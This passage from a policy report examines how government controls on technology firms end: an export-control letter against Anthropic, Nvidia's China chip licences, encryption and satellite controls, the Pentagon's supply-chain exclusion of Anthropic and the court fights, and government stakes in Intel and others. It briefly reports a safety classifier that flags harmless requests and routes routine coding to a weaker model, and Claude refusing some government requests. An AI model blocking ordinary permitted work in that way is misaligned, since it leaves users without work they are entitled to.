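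It is harder to know how much of this cooperation the directive caused. Anthropic had worked with the government on testing for nearly two years, and it described its commitments as a mixture of existing work and new proposals. The president's June order on voluntary model reviews came ten days before the directive. Some of the cooperation would probably have happened anyway, but Anthropic had just lost its best product for over two weeks and was in a poor position to refuse.

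It is not public whether the commitments still bind Anthropic in December 2026. Spencer Fane noted in July that their specific terms remained undisclosed, and that the letter defined no criteria for reimposing the control and gave no right to a hearing or appeal. The letter probably changed how other companies behaved too. Kessler told Congress in July that companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal" if they did not follow the voluntary process. OpenAI had already limited the first release of GPT-5.6 to approved partners at the government's request, though it objected that this should not become "the long-term default" (quoted in Gold, 2026, *White House lifts export control on Anthropic*).

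Customers got back a slightly different product. Anthropic warned that the new classifier would flag more harmless requests and send some routine coding and debugging to Opus 4.8, an older, weaker model. Within days, some users complained of tighter limits on coding and basic biology questions, according to *Fable's Return and Fallout*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI. Anthropic promised to reduce the false alarms, so this effect may have faded.

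Distrust among foreign customers may last longer. Some European lawmakers called Washington's power to cut off access a "kill switch" and argued that the European Union needed its own AI. In *Sovereign by necessity?*, Woodward and Rogoyski (2026) point out that businesses and governments in allied countries lost access without warning or contractual remedy. They advise other states to negotiate guarantees of access and to keep open-weight models, which users can run on their own machines, as a backup. They also concede that few states could afford to train their own frontier models, which limits how far customers can act on their distrust.

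### Nvidia's chips for China

Chinese buyers had more choice when the US government restricted and then allowed sales of Nvidia's H20, a weakened AI chip the company had designed for China to comply with earlier rules. On 9 April 2025 the government told Nvidia it needed a licence to sell the H20 in China, and days later said the requirement would last indefinitely. Nvidia took a $4.5 billion charge, mostly for stock and supply orders it could no longer use.

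Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, lobbied President Trump in person, and in mid-July the company announced that the government had promised to grant licences. In August the White House confirmed that it expected 15 per cent of the revenue in return. The arrangement was legally awkward because the Constitution forbids taxes on exports and the 2018 act forbids fees for licence applications. Later that month Nvidia told investors that the government had not published a regulation to put it into effect.

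Commerce kept the licence requirement for the H20 but began approving applications. Nvidia had permission to sell the chip again after about three months, but few customers bought it. Nvidia sold $4.6 billion of H20s in the quarter when the restriction took effect, and about $50 million in the quarter that ended in late October 2025, when licences were available.

The main reason was that the Chinese government now discouraged purchases. Its internet regulator summoned Nvidia at the end of July over alleged security flaws in the H20, which Nvidia denied, and officials then pressed large technology companies to avoid the chip. The *Financial Times* reported that Lutnick had caused offence in Beijing by saying on television that America wanted Chinese developers "addicted" to its technology while it withheld its best chips. Buyers also had a commercial reason for caution. A company that builds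 a data centre around one supplier's chips needs that supplier for years, and Washington had just cut off Nvidia's customers within days. Huawei's chips were less capable, but Chinese customers could buy them without US government permission.

This is the clearest case of sales failing to recover after the US allowed them again. China had wanted to replace American chips long before April 2025, so Nvidia would have lost some of these sales anyway, and Chinese buyers were probably stockpiling when they placed some of the earlier orders. Neither explains a fall of about 99 per cent in two quarters.

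In December 2025 Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the H200, a much more powerful chip, to approved Chinese customers if the US government received 25 per cent of the sales. In January 2026 BIS, which had refused most applications to sell such chips, began reviewing them case by case, subject to limits on volume and independent testing in the United States. In late February Nvidia reported that the US government had approved small amounts of H200s for Chinese customers, but that it had earned nothing from them and did not know whether China would let the chips in. American officials could lift their own restriction, but not the restrictions that the Chinese government had by then imposed.

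### Encryption software

Encryption scrambles data so that only someone with the right key can read it. Until 1996 the US government kept strong encryption on the Munitions List alongside weapons. Companies could easily export software with keys of up to 40 bits. A 40-bit key has about a trillion possible values, few enough for researchers with ordinary computers to try them all. Netscape, whose browser was then the most popular, offered a version with weaker encryption abroad than in the US.

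President Clinton moved commercial encryption to the Commerce Department's export control list at the end of 1996. At first, officials approved products with somewhat stronger encryption only if the exporter promised to build in a way for the authorities to recover keys. They dropped this requirement for 56-bit products in 1998. In January 2000, just over three years after the transfer, the department allowed companies to export most retail products with keys of any length after a single technical review.

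Officials faced several pressures to relax export controls on encryption. Foreign companies sold strong encryption that American companies could not export, and more than half the House co-sponsored a bill to relax the rules. In May 1999 a federal appeals panel held that the licensing of encryption source code violated free speech, although the full court later withdrew the decision for a rehearing that never took place. Officials could respond by amending their own regulations.

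Many browsers and servers still supported weak "export-grade" encryption fifteen years after the rules ended, because developers had never taken it out. In 2015 researchers showed that attackers could trick modern browsers and many websites into falling back on its short keys and then break them. The repeal had made this encryption unnecessary, but developers still had to remove it from their software.

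### Commercial satellites

By 1996 Clinton had also moved commercial communications satellites to the Commerce list. That February a Chinese rocket carrying an American-built satellite crashed just after launch, and American engineers took part in a review of the failure. Members of Congress later suspected that the engineers had helped China improve its missiles, which use similar technology. In October 1998 Congress passed a defense act that returned all satellites and their parts to the Munitions List from 15 March 1999 and left the president no power to move them off.

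American satellite manufacturers now needed the State Department's approval even for many technical discussions with foreign customers. Thales Alenia Space, a French-Italian manufacturer, responded by advertising satellites with no parts subject to American export controls, and China began launching them in 2007. Estimates of what American firms lost vary widely, partly because demand for satellites slumped after 2000 for unrelated reasons.

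In April 2012 the State and Defense departments told Congress that most communications satellites could safely return to the Commerce list. In January 2013 Congress gave the president back the power to move them, but kept a ban on exports to China. The agencies took another 22 months to write the rules and bring them into force, so most commercial satellites did not leave the Munitions List until November 2014.

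### Why the control by statute lasted longer

When a control starts to look mistaken, the officials who run it can loosen it for one product, see what happens, and tighten it again if they were wrong. Once Congress had put satellites on the Munitions List by name, no president could try this. Members of Congress who voted to change the law risked blame for any technology that later reached China, and most had little reason to take that risk because satellite makers were a small industry with few voters behind them.

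The comparison is imperfect because the two cases differ in other ways. Anyone could copy encryption software across a border, and foreign products were already good. Satellites are large, few and easy to track, so the control on them was easier to enforce and there was a better case for keeping it. Officials had also kept encryption on the Munitions List for decades before they relented. The last years of the satellite control are better evidence. By April 2012 the responsible departments wanted most satellites released, but the release took two years and seven months. Congress took about nine of those months, and the agencies' own rulemaking took most of the rest.

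When an agency imposes the control, a developer can therefore hope to be released sooner, but it is less protected from new controls afterwards. For example, Lutnick could have sent Anthropic another letter on 1 July. Mayer Brown suggests that BIS could instead list models with defined technical features in its holding category for newly controlled items. Under BIS's rules, such a listing lapses after a year unless the bureau extends it or moves the item to a permanent category, so developers would have a published standard and an end date.

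### The five questions

Whoever imposed an export control can generally end it. Commerce alone can withdraw a letter, but changing a listing takes a new BIS rule. To end a control written into statute, Congress and then the agencies must act. The letter to Anthropic lasted 18 days, and the effective ban on the H20 lasted about three months. Freeing encryption from controls took just over three years after officials began to loosen the rules, and freeing satellites took more than fifteen years after Congress imposed the controls.

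Ending a control costs the government little money, but the government gives up leverage and takes on responsibility if the technology then causes harm. Companies bear most of the expense of a control, through lost sales, written-off stock and whatever they concede in return for permission to export. Foreign competitors such as Huawei and Thales, which have no say in US policy, often benefit from keeping a control, as do domestic rivals whose products remain on sale. Under a revenue share, the US Treasury also benefits from keeping the licence requirement, because it earns money only if officials approve the exports and loses its claim to that money if they abolish the requirement.

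Lost customers are the hardest effect of export controls to reverse, especially when those customers have another supplier or their own government wants them to find one. Most of Nvidia's Chinese customers did not come back, even though Nvidia had the chips and eventually got the licences. American users of Fable 5 could return within a day because Anthropic still had the model and the users still wanted it.

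## Defense contracts and supply-chain exclusions

Governments also control AI developers by buying from them. A customer as large as the US Defense Department can set terms for using a model and leave if the developer refuses them. In March 2026 the department went further and excluded Anthropic from its supply chain by designating it a supply-chain risk. The government can end a contract with a single notice, but in December 2026 Anthropic was still in court over the exclusion.

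### What a defense contract controls

The terms of use matter most. On 9 January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told officials to put an "any lawful use" clause in every Defense Department contract for AI services. A developer that signs such a contract can no longer forbid a particular military use, so the only limits left are the law and the department's own policies.

A developer's terms of use can also restrict the government. Anthropic's usage policy for the department prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which a weapon attacks without a human decision. Anthropic had no technical way to enforce these limits, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). The company could not see the department's prompts or switch the model off.

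Security requirements make it harder for either side to end a defense contract. Anthropic went through 18 months of vetting before it could support classified projects, and it built separate models, called Claude Gov, for national security users. The department and its cloud providers test each new Claude model before deployment. A developer that leaves loses much of the value of this work, and the government has to put any replacement through similar tests.

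Contract revenue gives the government less control over a large developer than one might expect. Anthropic's agreement with the department was worth up to $200 million over two years. In November 2026 the company raised $81.3 billion in its stock market listing, about 400 times as much, according to *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude*, an article in the Romanian daily Adevărul. Far more money is at stake indirectly, because many contractors use Claude in what they sell to the military. Anthropic told the court that full enforcement of the government's measures would cost it 50 to 100 per cent of its revenue from defense contractors and related clients, and several billion dollars in 2026 alone. Anthropic has reason to estimate high because it is suing, but exclusion would be a bigger threat than a cancelled contract even if the losses were much smaller.

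### How each side can leave

The government can end most federal contracts at any time, without alleging fault, under a clause called termination for convenience. The government's contracting officer sends a written notice, and the supplier then stops work, cancels its subcontracts and submits a claim. For commercial products and services, the government pays a share of the price proportional to the work done, plus reasonable charges resulting from the termination. If it ended a $10 million contract when 40 per cent of the work was complete, it would owe $4 million plus, for example, the fee for breaking a lease on computers. It would not owe the profit the supplier had expected on the other $6 million.

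The government's right to end a contract for its own convenience is so basic to federal contracting that it may apply even when the contract omits it. In *G.L. Christian & Associates v. United States* (1963), the army had cancelled a housing project whose contract lacked a termination-for-convenience clause. The Court of Claims read the clause into the contract because procurement rules required it, so the builder could not recover its expected profits. A supplier can allege that officials ended a contract in bad faith, but courts presume good faith and rarely find otherwise.

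Suppliers have no matching right to end a contract early. A company that stops work early is normally in default, and the government can buy elsewhere and charge it the extra cost. The company generally has to keep working even while it disputes what the contract requires. The government often also has options to extend the contract without the supplier's consent. For most companies, the safe way to leave is to wait for the contract to expire and decline to sign another.

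Anthropic's July 2025 agreement was an "other transaction", a type of agreement exempt from most of these rules. The parties negotiate their own exit terms, which can include a right for the company to leave. Anthropic does not seem to have wanted to lock the department in, since Amodei repeatedly offered to help it move off Claude if it preferred another supplier.

### The dispute over "all lawful uses"

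The military had used Claude in connection with various operations since 2024, according to the court order reproduced in The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026). In autumn 2025, the Department of War and Anthropic discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the department's AI platform. The department told Anthropic to remove all its usage restrictions and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept its bans on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. It argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous weapons and that existing law did not anticipate the surveillance that AI makes possible.

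The department objected to giving a supplier any veto over lawful military decisions. Emil Michael, the under secretary who led the talks, later testified that Anthropic had wanted officials to call the company in real time if they needed an exception to one of its limits. If his account is right, the department had a serious practical objection, because officers can't reasonably be expected to wait for a supplier's permission during an operation.

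On 24 February 2026 Hegseth gave Anthropic until 5 pm on the 27th to accept. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, or he might instead use the Defense Production Act to force it to supply Claude without the restrictions.

It is doubtful whether the act would have allowed this. A company must generally accept a priority order, but Commerce's regulations normally let it refuse if the buyer will not meet the company's regular terms of sale or if the company does not supply the item. Anthropic could have argued that it did not sell unrestricted Claude. The government could have replied that it wanted the same software under a different contract. Commerce can also override the usual grounds for refusal. Hegseth never placed the order, so no court had to decide. If he had, and the order had survived any legal challenge, Anthropic would have lost even the right to stop supplying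 the government when its contract ended.

Amodei publicly refused on 26 February. The next afternoon, about an hour before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, giving departments that relied on it six months to do so. Hegseth then announced the designation and forbade any company that does business with the military from doing any business with Anthropic. He also said Anthropic would continue to serve the department for up to six months, and Trump threatened civil and criminal consequences if the company was unhelpful.

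### Why Anthropic had to win in two courts

Hegseth made two formal designations on 3 March, each under a different statute. Anthropic sued over both on 9 March, but Congress had allowed only the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, to hear challenges under one of the statutes.

| | Title 10, section 3252 | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act |
|---|---|---|
| Purchases covered | Sensitive national security systems | Most department purchases involving information technology |
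| Where a supplier sues | Federal district court | D.C. Circuit only |
| Must the supplier be malicious? | Yes, according to the district court | No, according to the D.C. Circuit |
| Position in early December 2026 | Struck down on 27 August | Upheld on 25 September, with a rehearing request pending |

Either designation could exclude Anthropic on its own, so the company had to defeat both, as Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer observes.

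On 26 March, 17 days after Anthropic sued, Judge Rita Lin of the district court in San Francisco temporarily blocked the designation before her, along with Trump's ban and Hegseth's order to contractors. On 27 August she ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims. She found that officials had punished the company for its public criticism, had given it no chance to respond beforehand, and had not considered less drastic measures, which the statute requires. The government conceded that no law supported Hegseth's ban on all business with Anthropic. But Lin did not order anyone to buy Claude, and the department could still end its contracts lawfully or choose another supplier.

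The D.C. Circuit refused on 8 April to suspend the other designation while it considered the case. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the judges weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against interference with the military's AI supply during a war. The United States had begun fighting Iran within days of the dispute. On 25 September the court upheld the designation 2–1. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote of "the deeply sobering prospect of overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly", as quoted in Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026).

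The two decisions are partly compatible. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) explains that the D.C. Circuit did not dispute Lin's finding that Anthropic had acted without bad motives. The court held that the 2018 act covers a supplier that could manipulate its product, whatever its intentions. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented because she thought both statutes required malice.

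The courts contradict each other on free speech. Lin found that Anthropic's public criticism had prompted the government's actions, whereas the D.C. Circuit found that the cause was the company's refusal to accept an essential contract term. Some evidence supports Lin. On 4 March, the day after the formal designation, Michael emailed Anthropic that the two sides were "very close" to a deal. An official who simply wanted better terms might well have written this, but it is hard to see why he would write it to a company he considered a likely saboteur.

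The D.C. Circuit's view of the technical risk could apply to almost any AI supplier. The government had dropped its claim that Anthropic could tamper with a model already in use. The judges thought it was enough that Anthropic trained the model and could alter a later version, and they pointed to times Claude had refused government users' requests. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reports that Judge Neomi Rao called the technology "a fundamental black box" at the hearing in May. Every frontier model fits that description, and the government had conceded to Judge Lin that Claude was no riskier than other frontier models. Even if a later defense secretary withdraws this designation, the decision will make it easier to impose another one, on Anthropic or on a competitor.

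On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban* reports the company's argument that the decision exposes American companies to punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands. The administration opposed the request on 18 November, according to Foretek (2026), and the court does not seem to have ruled by early December. Such requests usually fail, but Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer think this one has a better chance because of the dissent and the conflict with the California ruling. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks a rehearing is likely because the full court has reversed pro-executive rulings in three major cases since 2018.

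### What the exclusion requires of other companies

The surviving designation is the broader of the two. At a hearing on the other designation, the government accepted that a contractor could use Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, to write software for a national security system. A&O Shearman's *DoW and Anthropic showdown continues* warns that the 2018 act might forbid this. Under the contract clause that implements the act, a contractor must make reasonable inquiries about whether it uses an excluded product in performing the contract. It must report any such use within three business days and submit a plan for dealing with it within ten.

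In practice the scope remains unclear. Steptoe noted in October that the department had not posted a formal exclusion order on the government's contracting website, which it must do to apply the exclusion broadly. Instead, the department had told certain contractors to remove Anthropic's products from particular systems. A cautious contractor may stop using Claude altogether rather than work out what the exclusion covers. This makes the exclusion harder to reverse, because after withdrawing a designation the government will still not know which companies dropped Claude on their own initiative, and the withdrawal will not persuade them to return.

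### How long the military kept using Claude

On 5 March the department's chief information officer gave its components 180 days, until 1 September, to remove Anthropic's products. Civilian agencies had already begun to stop using them. The Office of Personnel Management blocked Claude on the day of Trump's announcement, and the Treasury removed it within about a week.

The military used Claude to support operations in the Iran war even after the talks had collapsed, according to a CNBC report cited in Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). On 20 November, when CNBC asked Michael whether the Pentagon was using Claude at all, he answered, "Not for sort of war activities". He also ruled out supply-chain work and the uses that Anthropic refuses to permit, but he did not rule out other uses. Operational use therefore ended between the spring and late November, and the public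 evidence is not enough to date it more precisely.

The litigation makes it hard to tell how much of this delay was technical. Lin's injunction blocked one of the designations from late March, but the other remained in force and the department was free to change suppliers. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse records that the department cancelled its contracts with Anthropic, but the government told Lin that it had not yet terminated Anthropic's federal contracts. The government's statement is probably the better evidence, at least for the period before her August ruling.

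The removal period was probably long because the military depended on Claude. It was already part of classified systems and other companies' products, and the department would have had to test and approve a replacement while fighting a war. Lin treated the government's continued dealings with Anthropic as evidence that it did not really fear sabotage. She may be right about the motives, but continued use alone is weak evidence, because an organisation can distrust a supplier and still need six months to replace it.

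### Maven, JEDI and SpaceX

Google left a military AI project far more easily in 2018. It was a subcontractor on Project Maven, which used machine learning to identify objects in drone footage. Thousands of employees signed a protest letter, and some resigned. That June, Google told staff it would not renew the contract when it expired the following March. The Pentagon continued with other suppliers, and Palantir, a data analysis company, later became the main one. Google's withdrawal also proved temporary. In February 2025 it dropped a promise not to develop AI for weapons, and in July it received an agreement with the same $200 million ceiling as Anthropic's.

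The Pentagon itself ended JEDI, a cloud computing contract worth up to $10 billion over ten years. It chose Microsoft in October 2019. Amazon sued, alleging that Trump's hostility towards the company had affected the award, and a judge halted the work in February 2020. In July 2021 the department terminated the contract for convenience. This was simple because the lawsuit had kept the military from moving much of its work to the system, and the department had guaranteed Microsoft only $1 million in orders. Replacing JEDI took another 17 months, until December 2022, when the department gave cloud contracts to Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle so it would no longer depend on one supplier.

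The government apparently looked for a way to drop SpaceX as a contractor and did not find one. In June 2025 Trump quarrelled with Elon Musk, the company's chief executive, and suggested cancelling his companies' government contracts. Musk threatened to retire the spacecraft that carried NASA's astronauts to the space station, then withdrew the threat within hours. In July the *Wall Street Journal* reported that officials had reviewed SpaceX's contracts and concluded that most were vital to the Defense Department and NASA. The government did not publish the review, so this account rests on the newspaper's sources, but it is plausible because SpaceX launched most American payloads and no competitor could have taken over that work quickly.

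### What predicts an easy exit

The number of substitutes seems to matter most. Other companies could analyse drone footage or run a cloud service, but few could launch military satellites or carry astronauts. Hegseth told Anthropic that he had many other suppliers. That was probably true over a year or two, but less so in the first week of a war, because a competing model could replace Anthropic's only after the department had approved it for the same systems.

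Some agencies dropped Claude within days, while the military's timetable was 180 days, in large part because Claude was integrated into classified systems. By contrast, the Pentagon ended JEDI before much depended on it. A government that wants to be able to switch developers can therefore prepare by approving two or more models for each classified system and making sure that software built around one will work with another.

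There is less evidence on the effect of trained users. When Google left Maven, the project was a small experiment, but by 2025 its successor system had more than 20,000 users, according to the head of the US agency that analyses satellite imagery. Replacing it now would presumably mean retraining many of them. However, none of these cases isolates the effect of training, because systems with many users also tend to be deeply integrated.

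These factors predict how easily a government can stop using a product, but they have little effect on how easily a supplier can escape an exclusion. That depends mainly on the courts and on whether the official who imposed the exclusion, or a successor, is willing to withdraw it.

### The five questions

A contracting officer can end a contract with a notice that takes effect within days, though replacing the product may take six months or more. The government pays for completed work and the costs of closing down, as well as for testing a new model and retraining staff. Rival suppliers have the most to gain from an exclusion. OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon within hours of the break with Anthropic. After a contract ends, the department keeps what it has learned about using AI and can require the next supplier to accept the "any lawful use" clause.

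A company that wants to leave a contract usually has to wait for it to expire. To end an exclusion, it must persuade the defense secretary to withdraw it or defeat it in court. The 2018 act requires the secretary to review such decisions every year, so a review should take place by March 2027, but on 20 November Michael still called Anthropic "definitely" a supply-chain risk. By early December the litigation had lasted nine months. Anthropic has also lost business that a court cannot restore by lifting the exclusion. One partner with a multi-million-dollar annual contract switched to a competing model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration, and more than a hundred corporate customers contacted Anthropic with concerns.

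## Government shareholdings

A government that owns shares keeps them until someone decides to sell, whereas a contract ends on a known date unless someone renews it. Getting an official to decide is usually harder than the sale itself, which can be quick if the company is listed on a stock exchange. The US government, for example, could probably sell its whole stake in Intel within a few months.

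### How governments acquire and dispose of shares

A government can buy shares, as the US Defense Department did in July 2025 when it agreed to put $400 million into MP Materials. It can convert money it has already promised into shares, which is how the US government acquired its stake in Intel. It can accept shares as a gift, which OpenAI has reportedly offered. Or it can demand them in return for something the company needs. CBS News reports that the Energy Department let Lithium Americas, which develops lithium deposits, defer loan payments in exchange for warrants to buy 5 per cent of the company.

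A government can dispose of its shares by selling them gradually on the stock exchange, selling large blocks through investment banks, selling them back to the company, or giving them to citizens. In 1979, British Columbia gave five shares in a provincial holding company to every resident who applied.

### The Intel stake

Intel had won up to $11 billion in grants under the CHIPS Act of 2022, which subsidises American chip factories. It had received only about $2.2 billion when the Trump administration stopped the payments in March 2025 to renegotiate, according to TechSpot's *Intel was told the government's 10% stake wasn't up for negotiation* (2026). That August, President Trump called for the resignation of Intel's chief executive, Lip-Bu Tan, and then asked him for a 10% stake in the company. According to court papers, a Commerce Department lawyer warned that refusal "will have consequences"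 he could not predict. Intel's directors found the terms unattractive but approved them within days. Intel's lawyers maintain that the board negotiated and won improvements.

Intel's *Form 8-K* (2025), a notice to investors filed that August, sets out the terms of the government's stake in the company. The government agreed to pay out $8.87 billion in return for up to 433.3 million shares, at an average of $20.47 each. The Commerce Department would get 274.6 million shares directly, while 158.7 million went into escrow until Intel received further payments. The government also got warrants for another 240.5 million shares at $20 each. It can use these only if Intel's ownership of its foundry business, which makes chips for other companies, falls below 51 per cent. The warrants expire in August 2030, five years after the deal closed.

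Commerce must vote its shares as Intel's board recommends, with some exceptions. For example, it can vote as it likes on any proposal to unwind or damage Intel's relationship with the government. It could therefore vote against other shareholders if they tried to push the government out.

Commerce could not sell anything for the first year, which ended in late August 2026. Since then it has been able to sell, but only in "broadly-syndicated offerings", in which a group of banks spreads the shares among many investors. Intel's summary of the agreement gives no deadline for selling. Intel's *Form 8-K* (2025) of 5 September reported that the company had already registered the shares and warrants for resale, but noted that Commerce might never sell them.

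Commerce could sell all its Intel shares and still hold the warrants. If Intel gave up control of the foundry business, the warrants would be worth roughly $10 billion at the early December share price of about $63. Other shareholders would bear that cost, so Intel would have a strong reason to keep the foundry until 2030 unless Commerce cancelled the warrants too.

### The MP Materials stake

The Defense Department paid $400 million for preferred stock in MP Materials, which it can convert into ordinary shares at about $30 each. It also received a ten-year warrant to buy ordinary shares. Together, the stock and warrant came to about 15 per cent of the company and made the department its largest shareholder.

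In the same deal, the government guaranteed that for ten years it will make up the difference if the price of MP Materials' main rare earth product falls below $110 a kilogram. It also promised that the company would have buyers for the magnets from a new factory. The price guarantee would remain in force if the government sold its shares. It makes the shares hard to value, because a buyer would be paying partly for the government's own promise.

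The government does not appear to have sold any of its stake in Intel or MP Materials. TechSpot reported at the end of November 2026 that the government still held roughly 433 million Intel shares, and CBS News still listed MP Materials among its holdings in December.

The government's percentage stake in Intel has shrunk because Intel has issued shares to others. Nvidia bought 214.8 million shares in December 2025, and Intel sold another 210.5 million to investors in August 2026. The government's holding was announced as 9.9 per cent and is now about 8 per cent, including the escrowed shares. Such dilution reduces a government's ownership without any official deciding to sell.

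### How long a sale would take

A simple formula gives the time needed to sell a holding on the stock exchange:

T = N / (p × V)

N is the number of shares held, V is the average number traded each day, and p is the fraction of that volume the seller can sell without moving the price much. A seller might aim for about 10 per cent. MarketBeat's *Intel (NASDAQ:INTC) Stock Price Up 4.2%* (2026) gives Intel's average volume as 119.1 million shares a day.

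| Share of daily volume (p) | All 433.3 million shares | Without the 158.7 million first put in escrow |
|---|---|---|
| 5 per cent | 73 trading days | 46 trading days |
| 10 per cent | 36 trading days | 23 trading days |
| 20 per cent | 18 trading days | 12 trading days |

At 10 per cent, the government could sell its entire stake in about seven weeks. In April 2026 it held just over 270 million shares directly, according to The Straits Times' *US government stake in Intel has jumped 300% to US$36 billion*, but it is unclear how many of the escrowed shares it now holds outright.

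Commerce could not sell its shares gradually on the exchange unless Intel agreed to change the contract, because such sales are not syndicated offerings. Intel's share sale in August is a better guide to how long an exit would take. The company raised $20 billion by selling 210.5 million shares at $95, according to Asianet Newsable's *US Government Reportedly Won't Participate In INTC's First Stock Sale Since 1971*, and the sale took days. The government's stake is about twice that size, so two or three offerings would be enough to sell it. Since banks usually make a seller wait a couple of months between offerings, a full exit might take three to six months.

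That estimate assumes willing buyers. Intel sold shares in August at a much higher price and with a large investor committed in advance. Investors might also pay less if they took a sale by the government as a sign that the government had lost confidence in Intel or would no longer protect it.

The formula does not work for an unlisted company, because no shares trade on an exchange and V is zero. OpenAI had filed confidentially for a stock market listing by July 2026. If the government received 5 per cent of the company and wanted to sell before trading began, it would have to find private buyers. Eastern Eye's *Why OpenAI wants the US government to own a £31.9 billion stake* values that holding at $42.6 billion, based on OpenAI's March valuation of $852 billion. That is more than six times the $6.6 billion of shares that current and former OpenAI employees sold to investors in October 2025,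 which was among the largest private sales of its kind. Private companies can also usually block a transfer or insist on buying the shares first, and some of the investors rich enough to pay would be foreign state funds that Washington might not want as part-owners of a frontier developer.

A listing would remove most of these problems, though existing shareholders typically have to wait about six months before selling. If investors then traded 0.5 per cent of OpenAI's shares each day, selling a 5 per cent stake at a tenth of that volume would take 5 / (0.1 × 0.5) = 100 trading days, or nearly five months. Selling a stake in Intel would be quicker because investors trade its shares unusually heavily, at about 2 per cent of the total a day.

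### General Motors and AIG

The US government has sold large stakes before. Starting in December 2008, it put $49.5 billion into General Motors before and during the carmaker's bankruptcy, and in July 2009 it received about 61 per cent of the reorganised company. The Treasury sold 412 million shares for about $13.5 billion when General Motors returned to the stock market in November 2010. To recover its full investment, it would have had to sell its remaining 500 million shares at about $53 each.

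By the summer of 2012 the share price was near $20. General Motors wanted the government out because it disliked the limits on executive pay and thought the nickname "Government Motors" put off customers. In September the *Wall Street Journal* reported that the company had proposed to buy back 200 million shares and that Treasury officials were not interested at that price. In December, a month after the presidential election, the Treasury sold the company 200 million shares at $27.50 each. It also announced that it would sell the rest within 12 to 15 months through a pre-arranged trading plan, and it sold the last of them on 9 December 2013. It had recovered $39 billion, which is consistent with the loss of about $10 billion that Fortune (2025) reports.

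The rescue of the insurer AIG was bigger and more profitable. In September 2008 the Federal Reserve lent AIG $85 billion in return for the right to a stake of almost 80 per cent, which a trust then held. The Fed and the Treasury eventually committed about $182 billion. After a reorganisation in January 2011, the Treasury owned 92 per cent of AIG. It sold its ordinary shares in six public offerings between May 2011 and December 2012, and AIG bought about $13 billion of them. The government recovered about $205 billion in all. It sold its last warrants back to AIG in March 2013.

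Once it began selling, the government took 19 months to sell almost all of a very large insurer and about three years to sell most of General Motors. The price was the main obstacle to selling the General Motors shares faster. The market could presumably have absorbed them more quickly, since the Treasury sold the last 300 million within a year of deciding to.

### Why a strategic stake has no natural end

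Politicians were under pressure to sell the government's shares in both General Motors and AIG. The bailouts were deeply unpopular, Congress had created a special inspector general to oversee the money, and the Obama administration promised in 2009 to sell as soon as practicable. Above all, once the two companies could raise money from private investors, it was hard to justify keeping the shares. Such pressure does not always lead to a sale, as the mortgage companies Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac show.

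By contrast, the government holds its Intel shares because it wants the United States to keep making advanced chips, and it will still want that in 2035. Officials can defend keeping the shares by arguing that Intel needs support if it does badly, or that the investment is working if it does well. The case for owning part of an AI developer would be similar, since the rivalry with China and the hope of sharing AI profits with the public have no obvious end date either.

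Officials may also put off selling whether the price falls or rises. Selling at a loss makes a paper loss real and brings them blame, while selling at a gain risks missing a further rise. Within a year, officials holding the Intel stake have had both reasons to wait. *The Government's $37 Billion Intel Round Trip Is a Warning* (Phillips, 2026) values the stake at about $61 billion at Intel's record price on 22 June 2026 and about $24 billion on 6 November. Ten days after the record, Trump boasted, "I think we made 60 or $70 billion in eight months." The paper gain at the peak was about $52 billion, and the Commerce Department could not yet sell.

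By August, when Intel priced its own offering, the stake was worth about $41 billion. In early December it was worth about $27 billion, still three times what the government paid. Any official who sells now will have to explain why the government did not sell in September. Phillips observes that Washington can hold the stake through such swings because it paid with grants and has no bills to meet. For the same reason, no financial pressure will force a sale.

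The government may also have no one responsible for selling its shares. By October, the administration had announced 43 deals involving shares or warrants, worth about $30 billion, according to Mint's *See the Trump administration stock portfolio that spans more than 40 companies*. Jonathan Hillman of the Council on Foreign Relations told the paper that Washington had "many dealmakers and no chief investment officer".

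### Cancellation by a court

A court could end the government's stake in Intel without a sale. In March 2026 Richard Paisner, an Intel shareholder, sued the company's directors and the Commerce Department in Delaware. His *Verified Stockholder Derivative Complaint* (2026) argues that no law allows the government to acquire shares in Intel, and that the board handed them over under threat in return for money the company had already earned or been promised. He asks the court to declare the contract void and cancel the shares. According to TechSpot, the Justice Department answers that the CHIPS Act expressly allows the arrangement.

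A former AIG shareholder brought a similar case over the 2008 rescue. In 2015 a federal judge ruled that the Federal Reserve had no authority to take AIG's shares, but awarded no damages because the company would have gone bankrupt without the rescue. An appeals court threw out that finding in 2017, ruling that the claim belonged to AIG, not its shareholders. Paisner has tried to avoid this problem by suing on Intel's behalf. Intel was also in less danger in 2025 than AIG was in 2008, so the government would find it harder to argue that shareholders lost nothing.

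Even if Paisner won, restoring Intel to its earlier position would be complicated. The 2025 agreement released the company from most of its duties under the original grant, which had tied payments to progress on its factories. If the agreement were voided, somebody would have to decide whether those duties came back and whether Intel could keep the money.

Congress could also force a sale. Intel warned investors that the Commerce Department can change the agreement on its own to comply with future federal law, so a statute requiring the government to sell by a certain date would probably override the contract.

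### Proposals for AI companies

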